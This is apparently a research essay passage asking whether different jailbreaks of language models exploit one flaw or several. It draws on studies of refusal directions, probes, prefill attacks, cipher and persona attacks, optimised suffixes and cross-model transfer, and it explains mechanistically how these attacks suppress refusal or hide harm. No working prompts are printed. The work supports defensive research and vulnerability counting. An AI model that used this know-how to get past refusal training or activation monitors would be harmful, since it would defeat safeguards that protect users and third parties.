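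But most vendors gave other reasons for excluding AI issues. Eight cited a lack of demonstrated impact and seven said the model was behaving as expected, while only two said a patch was impossible. If vendors excluded jailbreaks because models have no separate flaws, we would expect them to exclude prompt injection too, since it also exploits a model's imperfect handling of its input. The difference in treatment probably has more to do with who gets hurt, because prompt injection can expose another customer's data.

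The study covers public policies up to August 2025, so it leaves out the private programs in which OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks. A year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. By then, Anthropic had opened an unpaid channel where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

### Fragile patterns in data

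The best theoretical support for the sceptics comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. For example, an attacker might change a photograph of a cat so little that people see no difference, yet a classifier labels it a dog. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these errors come from real patterns in the data that are useful for classification but easy to disturb.

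They define a feature f as a function that gives each image x a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E means the average over images. A feature is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst change δ from a permitted set:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose the shape of the ears scores 0.9 on the first measure, and an attacker can lower this by at most 0.1. The score stays at or above 0.8, so the feature is robust. A faint texture scores 0.5, but the attacker can lower this to −0.5, so the texture helps the classifier with ordinary photographs and misleads it under attack. Standard training rewards the classifier for using both features.

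To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made small changes to images so that a standard model assigned them to the wrong class. They then labelled each image with that wrong class and trained a new classifier on these images. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled. But the new classifier did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the small changes must have contained patterns that also help classify real images.

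In a second experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features used by a robust model. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier that resisted attacks much better. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated this experiment and found little benefit against a stronger attack. Under that attack, the classifier's accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for one trained directly on attacked images. They attribute the gap to fragile features that remained in the rebuilt images.

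If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a classifier can be vulnerable without any mistake in its code or training procedure. This fits the sceptics' view, but it explains why models are vulnerable without establishing how many vulnerabilities they have. A classifier can rely on many fragile patterns, and an attacker may need to disturb only some of them, so each pattern could count as a separate flaw.

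Other researchers dispute the explanation itself. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile patterns are useful, on the grounds that if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes.

Crawford and colleagues sorted adversarial images into two kinds. They trained four more copies of each classifier from different random starting points and checked whether each image also changed the copies' answers. If it did, it probably exploited a pattern in the data; otherwise, they called it a bug in that particular classifier.

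The two kinds behaved differently when Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images. Of the ordinary adversarial images, 95% kept the wrong label the attacker had chosen, while 86% of those made specifically not to fool the copies went back to the correct label. A training method that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights also protected specifically against the bugs. So even an image classifier's errors can have distinguishable causes that respond to different repairs. Crawford and colleagues add that the two kinds probably lie on a continuous spectrum, which gives the sceptics some support.

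### From images to language models

These results apply most naturally to optimised strings like the one in R5. *Unleashing the Unseen* (2024) found that some features from harmless data can work as jailbreaks, and suggested that the strings attackers find may also contain meaningful features. This fits the idea that a jailbreak can exploit something useful that the model learned, such as following instructions about format.

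Personas and ciphers are less like adversarial images, because they change the prompt in ways anyone can see and may change what the user is asking for. A picture of a cat with a few altered pixels still shows a cat, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a request remains harmful inside a story. So although the image experiments make it plausible that language models will always have some jailbreaks, they can't show whether a persona and a cipher exploit the same flaw.

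### What would refute either side

The main reply to the sceptics is that the boundary must have parts we can tell apart, because repairs close some jailbreaks and leave others open, as happened in the *CHASE* experiment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They reject Google's claim that such fixes need long-term work, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

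A sceptic can accept all of this, because retraining may move the boundary near the training examples and leave it unchanged elsewhere. Nearby jailbreaks would then stop working while distant ones kept working, even with no natural division between them. Showing that the flaws are separate requires finding a point where the effect of a repair drops sharply.

Suppose a developer repairs jailbreak A and measures the repair transfer to four others, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (fully closed). Here are two invented results:

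| Result | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp drop | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gradual decline | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

In the first case, any threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 groups A with B and C. In the second, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 expands A's group from two jailbreaks to all five.

The sceptics would be wrong if, for many different jailbreaks, the transfer of a repair to other jailbreaks dropped off sharply, and other repair methods produced the same groups of jailbreaks. These tests would have to keep the rate of false refusals steady and let attackers adapt to each repair. The sceptics' opponents would be wrong if transfer declined gradually, if each repair method produced different groups, or if a repair built from any one type of jailbreak stopped all the others and did so better than a repair built from plain harmful requests.

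Nobody has run this test on enough types of jailbreak to settle the question. The transfers in *CHASE* could reflect a sharp drop or a gradual decline, and five attacks are too few to tell which.

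## Do different jailbreaks work through one internal route or several?

Researchers have also looked inside models for evidence of separate flaws. Under the internal criterion, jailbreaks exploit one flaw if they all suppress refusal in the same way, and several if they do it by different routes.

Some evidence favours a single route. Subtracting the jailbreak vector for one type of jailbreak usually stops the other types, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts reduce activity along the refusal direction. But several experiments published since early 2025 suggest that there are multiple routes.

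### A common pattern with different profiles

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues argue that jailbreaks generally follow a common pattern, weakening the parts of a model that produce refusals and strengthening the parts that produce agreement. They tested seven attack methods on five Llama and Vicuna models and looked for the attention heads that most affect whether a model refuses. In Llama 2 7B, one head mainly promotes apologetic words when the request is harmful, and another promotes informative words when the request is harmless.

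Their own measurements are less uniform. The table shows how active the two heads were in Llama 2 7B. A value of 1 is the refusal head's activity on plain harmful requests, or the agreement head's activity on harmless requests.

| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
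| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| GPTFuzz (evolves its prompts) | 0.28 | 0.07 |

GCG and PAIR left the refusal head fully active and increased the agreement head's activity. GPTFuzz did nearly the opposite, and ReNeLLM changed both. The effects also depend on the model, since GPTFuzz left the refusal head fully active in Vicuna 7B. Two heads are a small part of a model, so these results don't prove that the attacks have separate causes, but they make it hard to justify treating the attacks as one mechanism.

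### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested whether the signs of a successful jailbreak are the same for different attacks. They assembled 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests and ran them on five open models with three to eight billion parameters.

They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. Each probe looked at the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the jailbreak would succeed, before the model had written anything. A linear probe computes

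p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a probability. It can only pick up a property that varies along one direction, w. A non-linear probe has an intermediate layer, so it can learn more complicated rules. Suppose a jailbreak succeeds when exactly one of two numbers in the activation is high. No straight line separates the successes from the failures, but a non-linear probe can learn the rule.

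When the training and test data contained the same attack methods, the best probes were at least 70% accurate on every model and over 80% accurate on three. Guessing would have given 50%. Kirch and colleagues then left the most successful attacks out of training, one at a time. The table gives the average accuracy on the omitted attack, as a range over one linear and two non-linear kinds of probe.

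| Model | Accuracy on attacks left out of training |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 47–61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55–62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55–64% |
| Ministral 8B | 74–79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41–51% |

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit distinct features of the prompt, except in Ministral, which they describe as having no explicit safety training.

However, a probe's accuracy can fall sharply even when two types of attack share a feature. Suppose a probe predicts success for any score above 0. Among persona attacks, successes score 2 and failures score −1. Ciphers lower every score by 3, so successful ciphers score −1 and failed ones −4. The probe now predicts that every cipher will fail, although it still scores successful ciphers above failed ones. The same feature predicts success for both types, but ciphers need a lower cut-off. Testing how well the probe ranks attacks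 within each type would reveal this, but the published results for unfamiliar attacks give accuracy. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes can't detect.

To test whether the features affect behaviour, they gave five models 100 plain harmful requests and shifted the models' activations in the direction that a probe associated with success or failure. They limited the size of the shifts to preserve the models' general knowledge. Without shifts, the models complied with an average of 21% of requests. Shifts based on one of the non-linear probes raised this to 41% or lowered it to 4.8%, while those based on the linear probe only raised it to 28% or lowered it to 15%.

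So the probes had found something that influences whether a model complies. But these requests contained no jailbreaks, so the experiment can't show that a persona and a cipher depend on different features. To show that, someone would have to block personas with a probe trained on them and check whether ciphers still worked.

### More than one refusal direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for several refusal directions in the same model, using optimisation instead of averaging activations. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that removing it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

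They found whole regions of such directions, which they call refusal cones. A cone consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. The vectors b₁ to bₙ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and n is the cone's dimension. If b₁ is (1, 0) and b₂ is (0, 1), the cone contains (3, 4) but not (3, −4). Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions.

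A five-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, and all of them could act on one mechanism, so five dimensions don't imply five flaws. Even directions at right angles can interact, because a model's later layers mix what the earlier ones produce. In experiments, removing one direction also reduced activity in later layers along another direction at right angles to it.

They therefore defined a stricter test. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed this test and still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together raised the attack success rate, and removing four or more raised it above the rate from removing the ordinary refusal direction. If the directions had all acted on a single mechanism, removing a second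 or third should have added little.

This is good evidence that a model has several parts an attacker could disable, but weaker evidence that ordinary jailbreaks disable different ones. Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG to find strings that suppressed one of the independent directions, and those strings jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. A prompt can therefore suppress that direction, but they designed the search to find prompts that would. They also point out that they optimised every direction towards the same target answers, so they may have missed mechanisms that differ more.

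Different directions may also control how a model refuses rather than whether it refuses. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found two directions about 75 degrees apart in Gemma 2 9B, one for each of two categories of refusal, and warns that a jailbreak that defeats one may not affect the other. But steering along a single direction changed the vocabulary of the refusal, and the model still refused. Joad and colleagues found a similar result with their 11 categories.

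### Recognising harm and refusing

A model might fail to refuse because it doesn't represent a request as harmful, or because it does but answers anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to mark where it ends. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the message and at the last of these added tokens. Requests clustered by whether they were harmful at the end of the message, even when the model wrongly refused or complied with them, and by whether the model refused at the end of the added tokens. The difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at the end of the message gives a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction.

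To check that the two directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues followed harmless requests with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which they take as evidence that the model's judgement of harm hadn't changed.

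The second half of this result has another possible explanation. A reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong forum post about the work, asked what counted as a refusal in this test. The researchers replied that the answer "No" did, and that the refusal direction mostly seems to make the model produce refusal words directly. Steering along that direction may therefore have pushed the model towards "No" regardless of its judgement. The test shows that the directions have different effects, but it doesn't show that steering towards refusal leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged.

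Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. According to *SpecCloak* (2026), Chowdhury and colleagues found that role play in particular weakens the step from recognising harm to refusing. Other jailbreaks seem to hide the harm from the model. Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models they tested, but the biggest drops came from distractors and poems, which weren't the most successful types. If hiding harm were the only route, we would expect success rates to follow the size of the drop more closely.

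### Three attacks, three positions

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals for three kinds of attack on Llama 3.1 8B. It compared late-layer activations from successful jailbreaks, first before the model began its answer and then while it was writing.

| Attack | Harmfulness before the answer | Refusal before the answer | Signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | Active | Suppressed | Like other harmful answers |
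| PAIR (rewritten request) | Suppressed | Active | Like other harmful answers |
| CodeAttack (request hidden in code) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weaker, in a separate region |

This is the clearest published case of different attacks producing the same result through different internal states. The PAIR result also counts against the idea that every jailbreak suppresses refusal. He et al. likewise found that PAIR left the refusal head fully active in Llama 2 7B, so two studies agree on this despite using different models and measurements. However, PAIR rewrites the request itself, so a low harmfulness signal may be partly correct if the new version really is milder.

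Chua and colleagues then retrained the model so that harmful inputs activate both directions together. This cut the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of 4.7 on Llama 3.1 8B and by about the same factor on Qwen 2.5 7B, without increasing false refusals.

This repair doesn't show that there is a single flaw, because the training has several parts. It links harmfulness to refusal in both the prompt and the answer, since a link in the prompt alone would miss attacks that disguise the harm there. It also includes ordinary refusal training.

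### An attack that leaves the request alone

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) traces the prefill attack in detail. The attacker writes an agreeable opening to the model's reply, and the model continues from there. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the attack cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%.

The attack can't hide the request's harmfulness, because the model processes the request before it reaches the planted words. Its activation at the end of the prompt is identical with and without them. To find where refusal fails, Kwon added the harmfulness direction back at different points in the reply. Adding it throughout restored refusal in 41% of cases, and adding it only in the first half restored it in 42%. Adding it only in the second half restored refusal in just 6% of cases, even at double the strength.

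Kwon's controls are a good model for this kind of research. In one test, Kwon replaced the activation at the start of the reply with an average from harmful requests, and every refusal came back. But an average from harmless requests had the same effect. The replacement had simply disrupted the attack, so Kwon discounted the result.

Kwon ran another control on a base model, which has had no safety training. Blocking attention from the early part of the reply to the planted words reduced the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left the share at 64%. The attack therefore seems to depend mainly on a model's ordinary tendency to continue a text, not on a defect that safety training introduced.

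A prefill attack does not affect a monitor that reads the activation at the end of the prompt, but Kwon notes that jailbreaks which change the prompt can degrade the monitor. A developer who installed such a monitor could stop the prefill attack and still be exposed to CodeAttack.

### Every successful jailbreak ends in an answer

Every successful jailbreak ends with the model answering a request it should have refused, so these attacks are bound to look alike at the last step, whatever caused the model to answer.

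The nine bugs in the cxxfilt experiment all ended in a crash too. A programmer could block the visible effect of all nine at once by adding code that catches every crash and restarts the program, but there would still be nine mistakes to correct.

The same thing could happen in a model. Suppose it measures how harmful a request looks, h, and multiplies that by g, which sets how strongly harm leads to refusal. The model refuses if the result, r = h × g, is at least 5.

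| Prompt | h | g | r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 10 | 1 | 10 | Refuses |
| Rewritten request | 1 | 1 | 1 | Answers |
| Persona | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | Answers |
| Harmless request | 1 | 1 | 1 | Answers |

The two jailbreaks exploit different flaws, because restoring h to 10 stops only the rewritten request and restoring g to 1 stops only the persona. Neither change affects the harmless request. A researcher who looks only at r will conclude that the jailbreaks are the same. Adding 5 to r stops both, as subtracting a jailbreak vector might, but it also makes the model refuse the harmless request.

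Repairing the last step would be a shared defence against several causes, much like the code that catches crashes, although someone who favours a single flaw could argue that the last step is itself the weak point. The repair could work if the final signal still differs between jailbreaks and harmless requests. In the table it doesn't, so no adjustment to the threshold can separate them. Real jailbreaks are rarely this well hidden, so a repair near the end may stop many of them.

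Real models are also messier than this example. PAIR's jailbreaks, for instance, succeed with the refusal direction active, which the formula doesn't allow.

### At which layer should a difference count?

Every prompt is different at the first layer, so counting routes there would again separate jailbreaks by their wording, while all successful jailbreaks look alike at the output. Between those layers, the number of routes a researcher finds can depend on which layer they examine.

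He et al. trained probes at each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classed most jailbreaks as harmless. In the last ten layers of Llama 2 7B, they split the attacks into two groups, classing AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful and ReNeLLM prompts as harmless. Some of the similarity in the early layers may come from probe errors, since the probes became highly accurate only around the tenth layer.

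Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. At layer 12, a researcher could hardly tell an attack that hides harm from one that blocks refusal. Ball and colleagues took their jailbreak vectors from a middle layer, and a similar overlap there might be one reason why the vectors stopped so many different attacks. The comparison is uncertain because they used other models.

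Even a single jailbreak can have different explanations at different layers of a model. Kumar and Ahuja examined an AutoDAN prompt that worked on Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 11, they restored refusal by strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and weakening one that responds to harmless questions about code. At layer 3, they needed five changes, most of which weakened features linked to harmless text. They had trouble interpreting some of the layer 3 features, so that explanation is less reliable.

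Choosing a layer in advance is therefore as arbitrary as choosing a similarity threshold for text. It makes more sense to restore one part of the computation and see which jailbreaks still work. If this stops one type of jailbreak but not another, that difference should count in deciding whether they are the same vulnerability, whatever layer it is in.

### An experiment that could decide

The example with h and g suggests how to test this on a real model. Researchers would collect successful jailbreaks of many types, including personas, rewritten requests, ciphers and optimised strings. They would restore the harmfulness signal in each to the level the plain request produces, and record which jailbreaks stopped working. In a separate run, they would leave that signal unchanged and restore only its influence on refusal.

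If there is one route, each change should stop all the types of jailbreak to a similar degree. If there are at least two, restoring harmfulness should stop rewritten requests but not personas, and restoring the influence on refusal should stop personas but not rewritten requests. The test would also show whether CodeAttack's refusal signal is low only because its harmfulness signal is, in which case restoring harmfulness alone would be enough to stop it.

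The researchers would need to compare each change with a random one of the same size, and with one taken from harmless prompts, as Kwon did. They would also need to check that the model still answers harmless requests, including those that merely sound dangerous.

A change that stops no jailbreaks is hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* reports that removing the three most influential features from each of four successful jailbreaks stopped none of them. The paper suggests that the cause is spread over many pathways, but the researchers may have removed the wrong features, and four jailbreaks is a very small sample.

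None of these studies has run the full test. Kwon studied one attack, Chua and colleagues repaired the different routes together, and Kirch and colleagues intervened on requests that contained no jailbreak. Still, the evidence now favours more than one route. If the results for DAN and CodeAttack carry over to the six reports, the personas in R1 and R2 exploit a different flaw from the ciphers in R3 and R4, which raises the count of internal flaws from one to at least two. R5 could belong with the personas or be a third flaw, because Arditi and colleagues found an optimised string that strongly suppressed the refusal direction, while He and colleagues found that GCG's strings left the refusal head in Llama 2 7B fully active.

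### Small models and missing classifiers

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, although Chua and colleagues also studied models with 70 and 72 billion. The number of routes might grow with model size, since Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen models supported refusal cones with more dimensions.

Research on internal mechanisms has mostly used attacks from academic papers, and these also differ from the attacks that defeat deployed systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 relied on ciphers.

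A cipher jailbreak may also have to get past a separate classifier, and none of these measurements of the main model would reveal a flaw in that classifier.

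## Does an attack that works on many models reveal one flaw?

Jailbreaks often transfer, meaning they succeed on models other than the ones their makers attacked. This raises two questions that are easy to confuse. If R1's persona works on two models, do the models share one flaw, or does each have its own? And if R1 and R3 work on exactly the same models, do they exploit the same flaw?

### The CVE rule on shared code

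For ordinary software, the CVE Program has an established rule for when one attack works on two products. The products must share one identifier if they are vulnerable because they "share the vulnerable code" (CVE Program rules, version 4.2.0, rule 4.2.13). If they don't share the code, or it's unclear whether they do, each product should get its own identifier.

If it's unclear whether two issues in one product can be fixed independently, they share an identifier. Across products, doubt has the opposite effect and leads to separate identifiers. By analogy, a reviewer who knew nothing about the causes would count two jailbreaks of one model as one flaw, but would count a jailbreak that works on two models as two flaws.

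The rules on shared flaws are hard to apply even to software. Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules* (2024) compares two flaws in HTTP/2, a protocol for sending web pages. Rapid Reset got a single identifier for the protocol, while CONTINUATION Flood got dozens for the affected products and none for the protocol. Neither flaw affected every use of the protocol, and no single fix removed either one, so we can learn little from the two counts about how the flaws differ.

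### What two models can share

Shared weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the closest equivalent to shared code. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, so a persona that defeats that model's refusal training exploits the same flaw in both. If the persona instead gets past a classifier that only Fable 5 has, the flaw is only in Fable 5.

Models with different weights often still share a base model or much of their training data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much each kind of sharing matters. They started with 75 base models, three pretrained separately on each of 25 datasets. They then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

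For every pair of models, they correlated how often each prompt got past refusal, correcting for the noise of having only 20 answers. The average correlation was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models trained on different data.

So sharing a pretraining run is rather like sharing code, while sharing data adds little. Chang and colleagues repeated one run with the same data in the same order and the same starting weights. The resulting models had a correlation of about 0.84 with those from the original run, only slightly higher than the correlation between models from different runs on the same data. The data mattered more for how often a model failed, accounting for about half of the variation.

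The models were small, with at most a billion parameters. The automated judge missed many refusals, but human labels on four of the models showed a similar gap between shared and separate runs. The correlation between models with different data was probably high because they shared other things, including their safety training, and because some prompts work on almost any model.

Experiments on models that accept images also suggest that shared components matter. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, optimised text strings against two such models at a time and tried them on 14 others. A single string could succeed on anywhere from none to all of the requests, depending on the model. Some evidence suggested that strings transferred better to models built on the same language model, but sharing the image-processing component made little difference.

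### Strength and similarity

Models that share no weights may still process text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He tested whether this similarity predicts that a jailbreak that works on one model will work on another in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025). They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, for 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model.

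An automated judge scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). With scores s₁ to s₁₀, the study defines

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = the largest of s₁ to s₁₀

If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.9, the jailbreak has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. The difference matters because answers vary widely. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

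To measure similarity between models, Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded an activation for each one, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Each model's lists form a set of links, G, and the similarity of two models is

m = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

or the number of links the models share divided by the number that appear in either. If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours for every prompt, m is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure depends only on which prompts are close together, so it can compare models whose activations have different lengths.

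They then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it would work on another, meaning that its success there reached 0.5. They measured this as the chance that a jailbreak that worked on the second model had been stronger on the first than one that failed. Prediction was never poor between highly similar models, but it ranged from poor to good between dissimilar ones, so similarity seems sufficient but not necessary for transfer.

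The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are successive 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Angell and colleagues also chose to measure similarity at the layer that best predicted transfer, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would with a layer chosen in advance.

### Distillation with harmless answers

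A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues also made models more similar. They used distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. The teachers answered 52,000 requests, all harmless. To keep each student from losing its safety training, the researchers added 5,120 of its own refusals to its training data.

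They tried three pairs from different families. In the largest pair, with Gemma 2 27B as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 14B as the student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher, whether they came from the fixed set of prompts or were new strings optimised against the student.

The teacher didn't change, so neither did its flaws, but distillation made the student a better stand-in for finding them. The student may have acquired the same weaknesses, or the added refusals may have made it harder to jailbreak. In that second case, only the more powerful attacks would still count as strong, and those would work better against any target. A student trained on its own harmless answers and the same refusals would be a useful control.

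### Is the flaw in the representations?

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a flaw in how models represent the context of a prompt, which is more fundamental than a failure of safety training to generalise.

Their results support the weaker claim that models which process ordinary text similarly tend to fail on the same prompts. Safety training uses examples to teach a model what to refuse, and the model also refuses other prompts that it represents as similar to those examples. Two models with similar representations would therefore refuse many of the same prompts and fail to refuse many of the same harmful ones. Poor generalisation could produce this pattern even if the representations themselves were not flawed.

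Text attacks can also transfer between models with different internals, as Gupta and colleagues proved in a simple case. Suppose one model represents a prompt as (3, 1), multiplies those numbers by weights of 2 and 1, and adds the results to get 7. Another model reverses the order of both the numbers and the weights, so its output is also 7. If the models differ only in this way, every text jailbreak that works on one works on the other. But adding (1, 0) to the representation raises the first model's output by 2 and the second's by only 1.

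This limits what the internal criterion can show across models. A jailbreak vector from one model may do nothing useful in another, even if the two models respond identically to every prompt. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that in real language models, attacks optimised as lists of numbers instead of words mostly failed on other models unless the models' representations were closely aligned.

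*AnchorRep* (2026) takes the opposite approach to distillation. It describes a defence against transfer that pushes a model's representations away from a reference, and reports that this blocked every string in one test. Attacking the defended model directly would be necessary to show whether the defence repaired a flaw or only hid it from attackers using other models.

### Strings that seemed to work everywhere

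The idea that one attack can expose a weakness common to most language models owes much to Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They introduced GCG and used it to optimise strings like R5's on small open models, then tried those strings on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

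| Model | Better of two strings made on Vicuna | At least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 31.7 | 66.0 |

The higher figures come from counting four strings as one attack, which makes sense if an attacker can try all four. They are less useful for deciding whether the models share a flaw, because different strings may have worked on different models.

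Vicuna's developers trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so it is partly distilled from ChatGPT. This might explain some of the transfer to GPT-3.5, and the later distillation experiment is consistent with that explanation. It doesn't explain the transfer to PaLM 2, which Google developed.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested the same kind of string on 13 open models and found inconsistent transfer. It reproduced the result for GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4. Strings made on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 didn't reliably work on the 13-billion-parameter version, or vice versa.

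Strings optimised directly on the larger Llama model raised its attack success rate by an average of only four percentage points, so their failure on the smaller one is too little evidence to conclude that the two models have different flaws.

Later work explains some of this inconsistency. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, made 10,000 strings for each of four small models. Within a model, a string was more likely to work on new requests if it pushed activations further from the refusal direction. How similar the old and new requests were in meaning mattered much less.

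Attack strings made on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than strings made on Qwen worked on Llama. As with one-way repair transfer, we can't use this asymmetry to sort flaws into groups. It also suggests that the number of models an attack works on partly reflects how strong the attack is.

### Transfer to newer models

Experiments published in 2026 still find a good deal of transfer, but it varies widely by target. *JailBound* (2026) developed attacks on one open Qwen model and tested them unchanged on others. The attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 41% to 44% on two small open models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) transferred 40 attacks to commercial models. Claude Opus refused 26 outright and Claude Sonnet refused 25, while no OpenAI or Google model refused more than four.

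The survey *SoK* (2026) found that even the attack method that transferred best succeeded on other models only about 43% of the time on average. It attributes transfer to regions of the models' internal representations that safety training missed in every model. That would make the flaw common to the models, but transfer rates can't show whether they share one gap or have several similar ones.

An attack may not transfer even between models in the same family. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) optimised one string on Gemma 2 2B that worked on 10 of 22 requests. The same string worked on 2 of those requests on the older Gemma 1.1 2B and on none of them on the larger Gemma 2 9B.

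Some attacks seem to transfer only because the target model already complies with some harmful requests. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested images optimised on a small open model. On GPT-5, harmful requests succeeded 26% of the time with the paper's new attack and 24% of the time with no attack. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack lowered the success rate from 30% to 20%. Without these baselines, someone might have concluded that both models shared a flaw with the small one.

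### 130, 91 and 11

The same questions apply to successive versions of one company's model. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 jailbreaks in 0DIN's existing catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 test ended early, when Anthropic suspended access to the model in June, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum.

Hall sees steady progress in these figures, and an attacker who relied on the catalogue would have had fewer working options on Fable 5. But Hall doesn't explain how 0DIN decides that two entries are different, and 0DIN's public index has separate entries for tactics that look very similar, so the figures are hard to interpret as counts of flaws.

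Suppose the 130 entries exploit ten flaws, and 39 of the entries are versions of one persona. If Anthropic repairs the flaw behind that persona, the count falls by 30%, to 91, although only one of the ten flaws has been fixed. Now suppose the next model blocks most of the remaining entries by recognising their wording. Eleven still work, including at least one for each of the nine remaining flaws. The count has fallen by another 88% without any more flaws being fixed.

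The real figures could just as well come from dozens of flaws that each need a separate repair. To find out, 0DIN would need to publish which entries worked on which model, how many entries it tried before losing access, and a rule for grouping them. It would also need to check which model answered each request, because Opus 4.8 takes over when Fable 5's classifiers block one.

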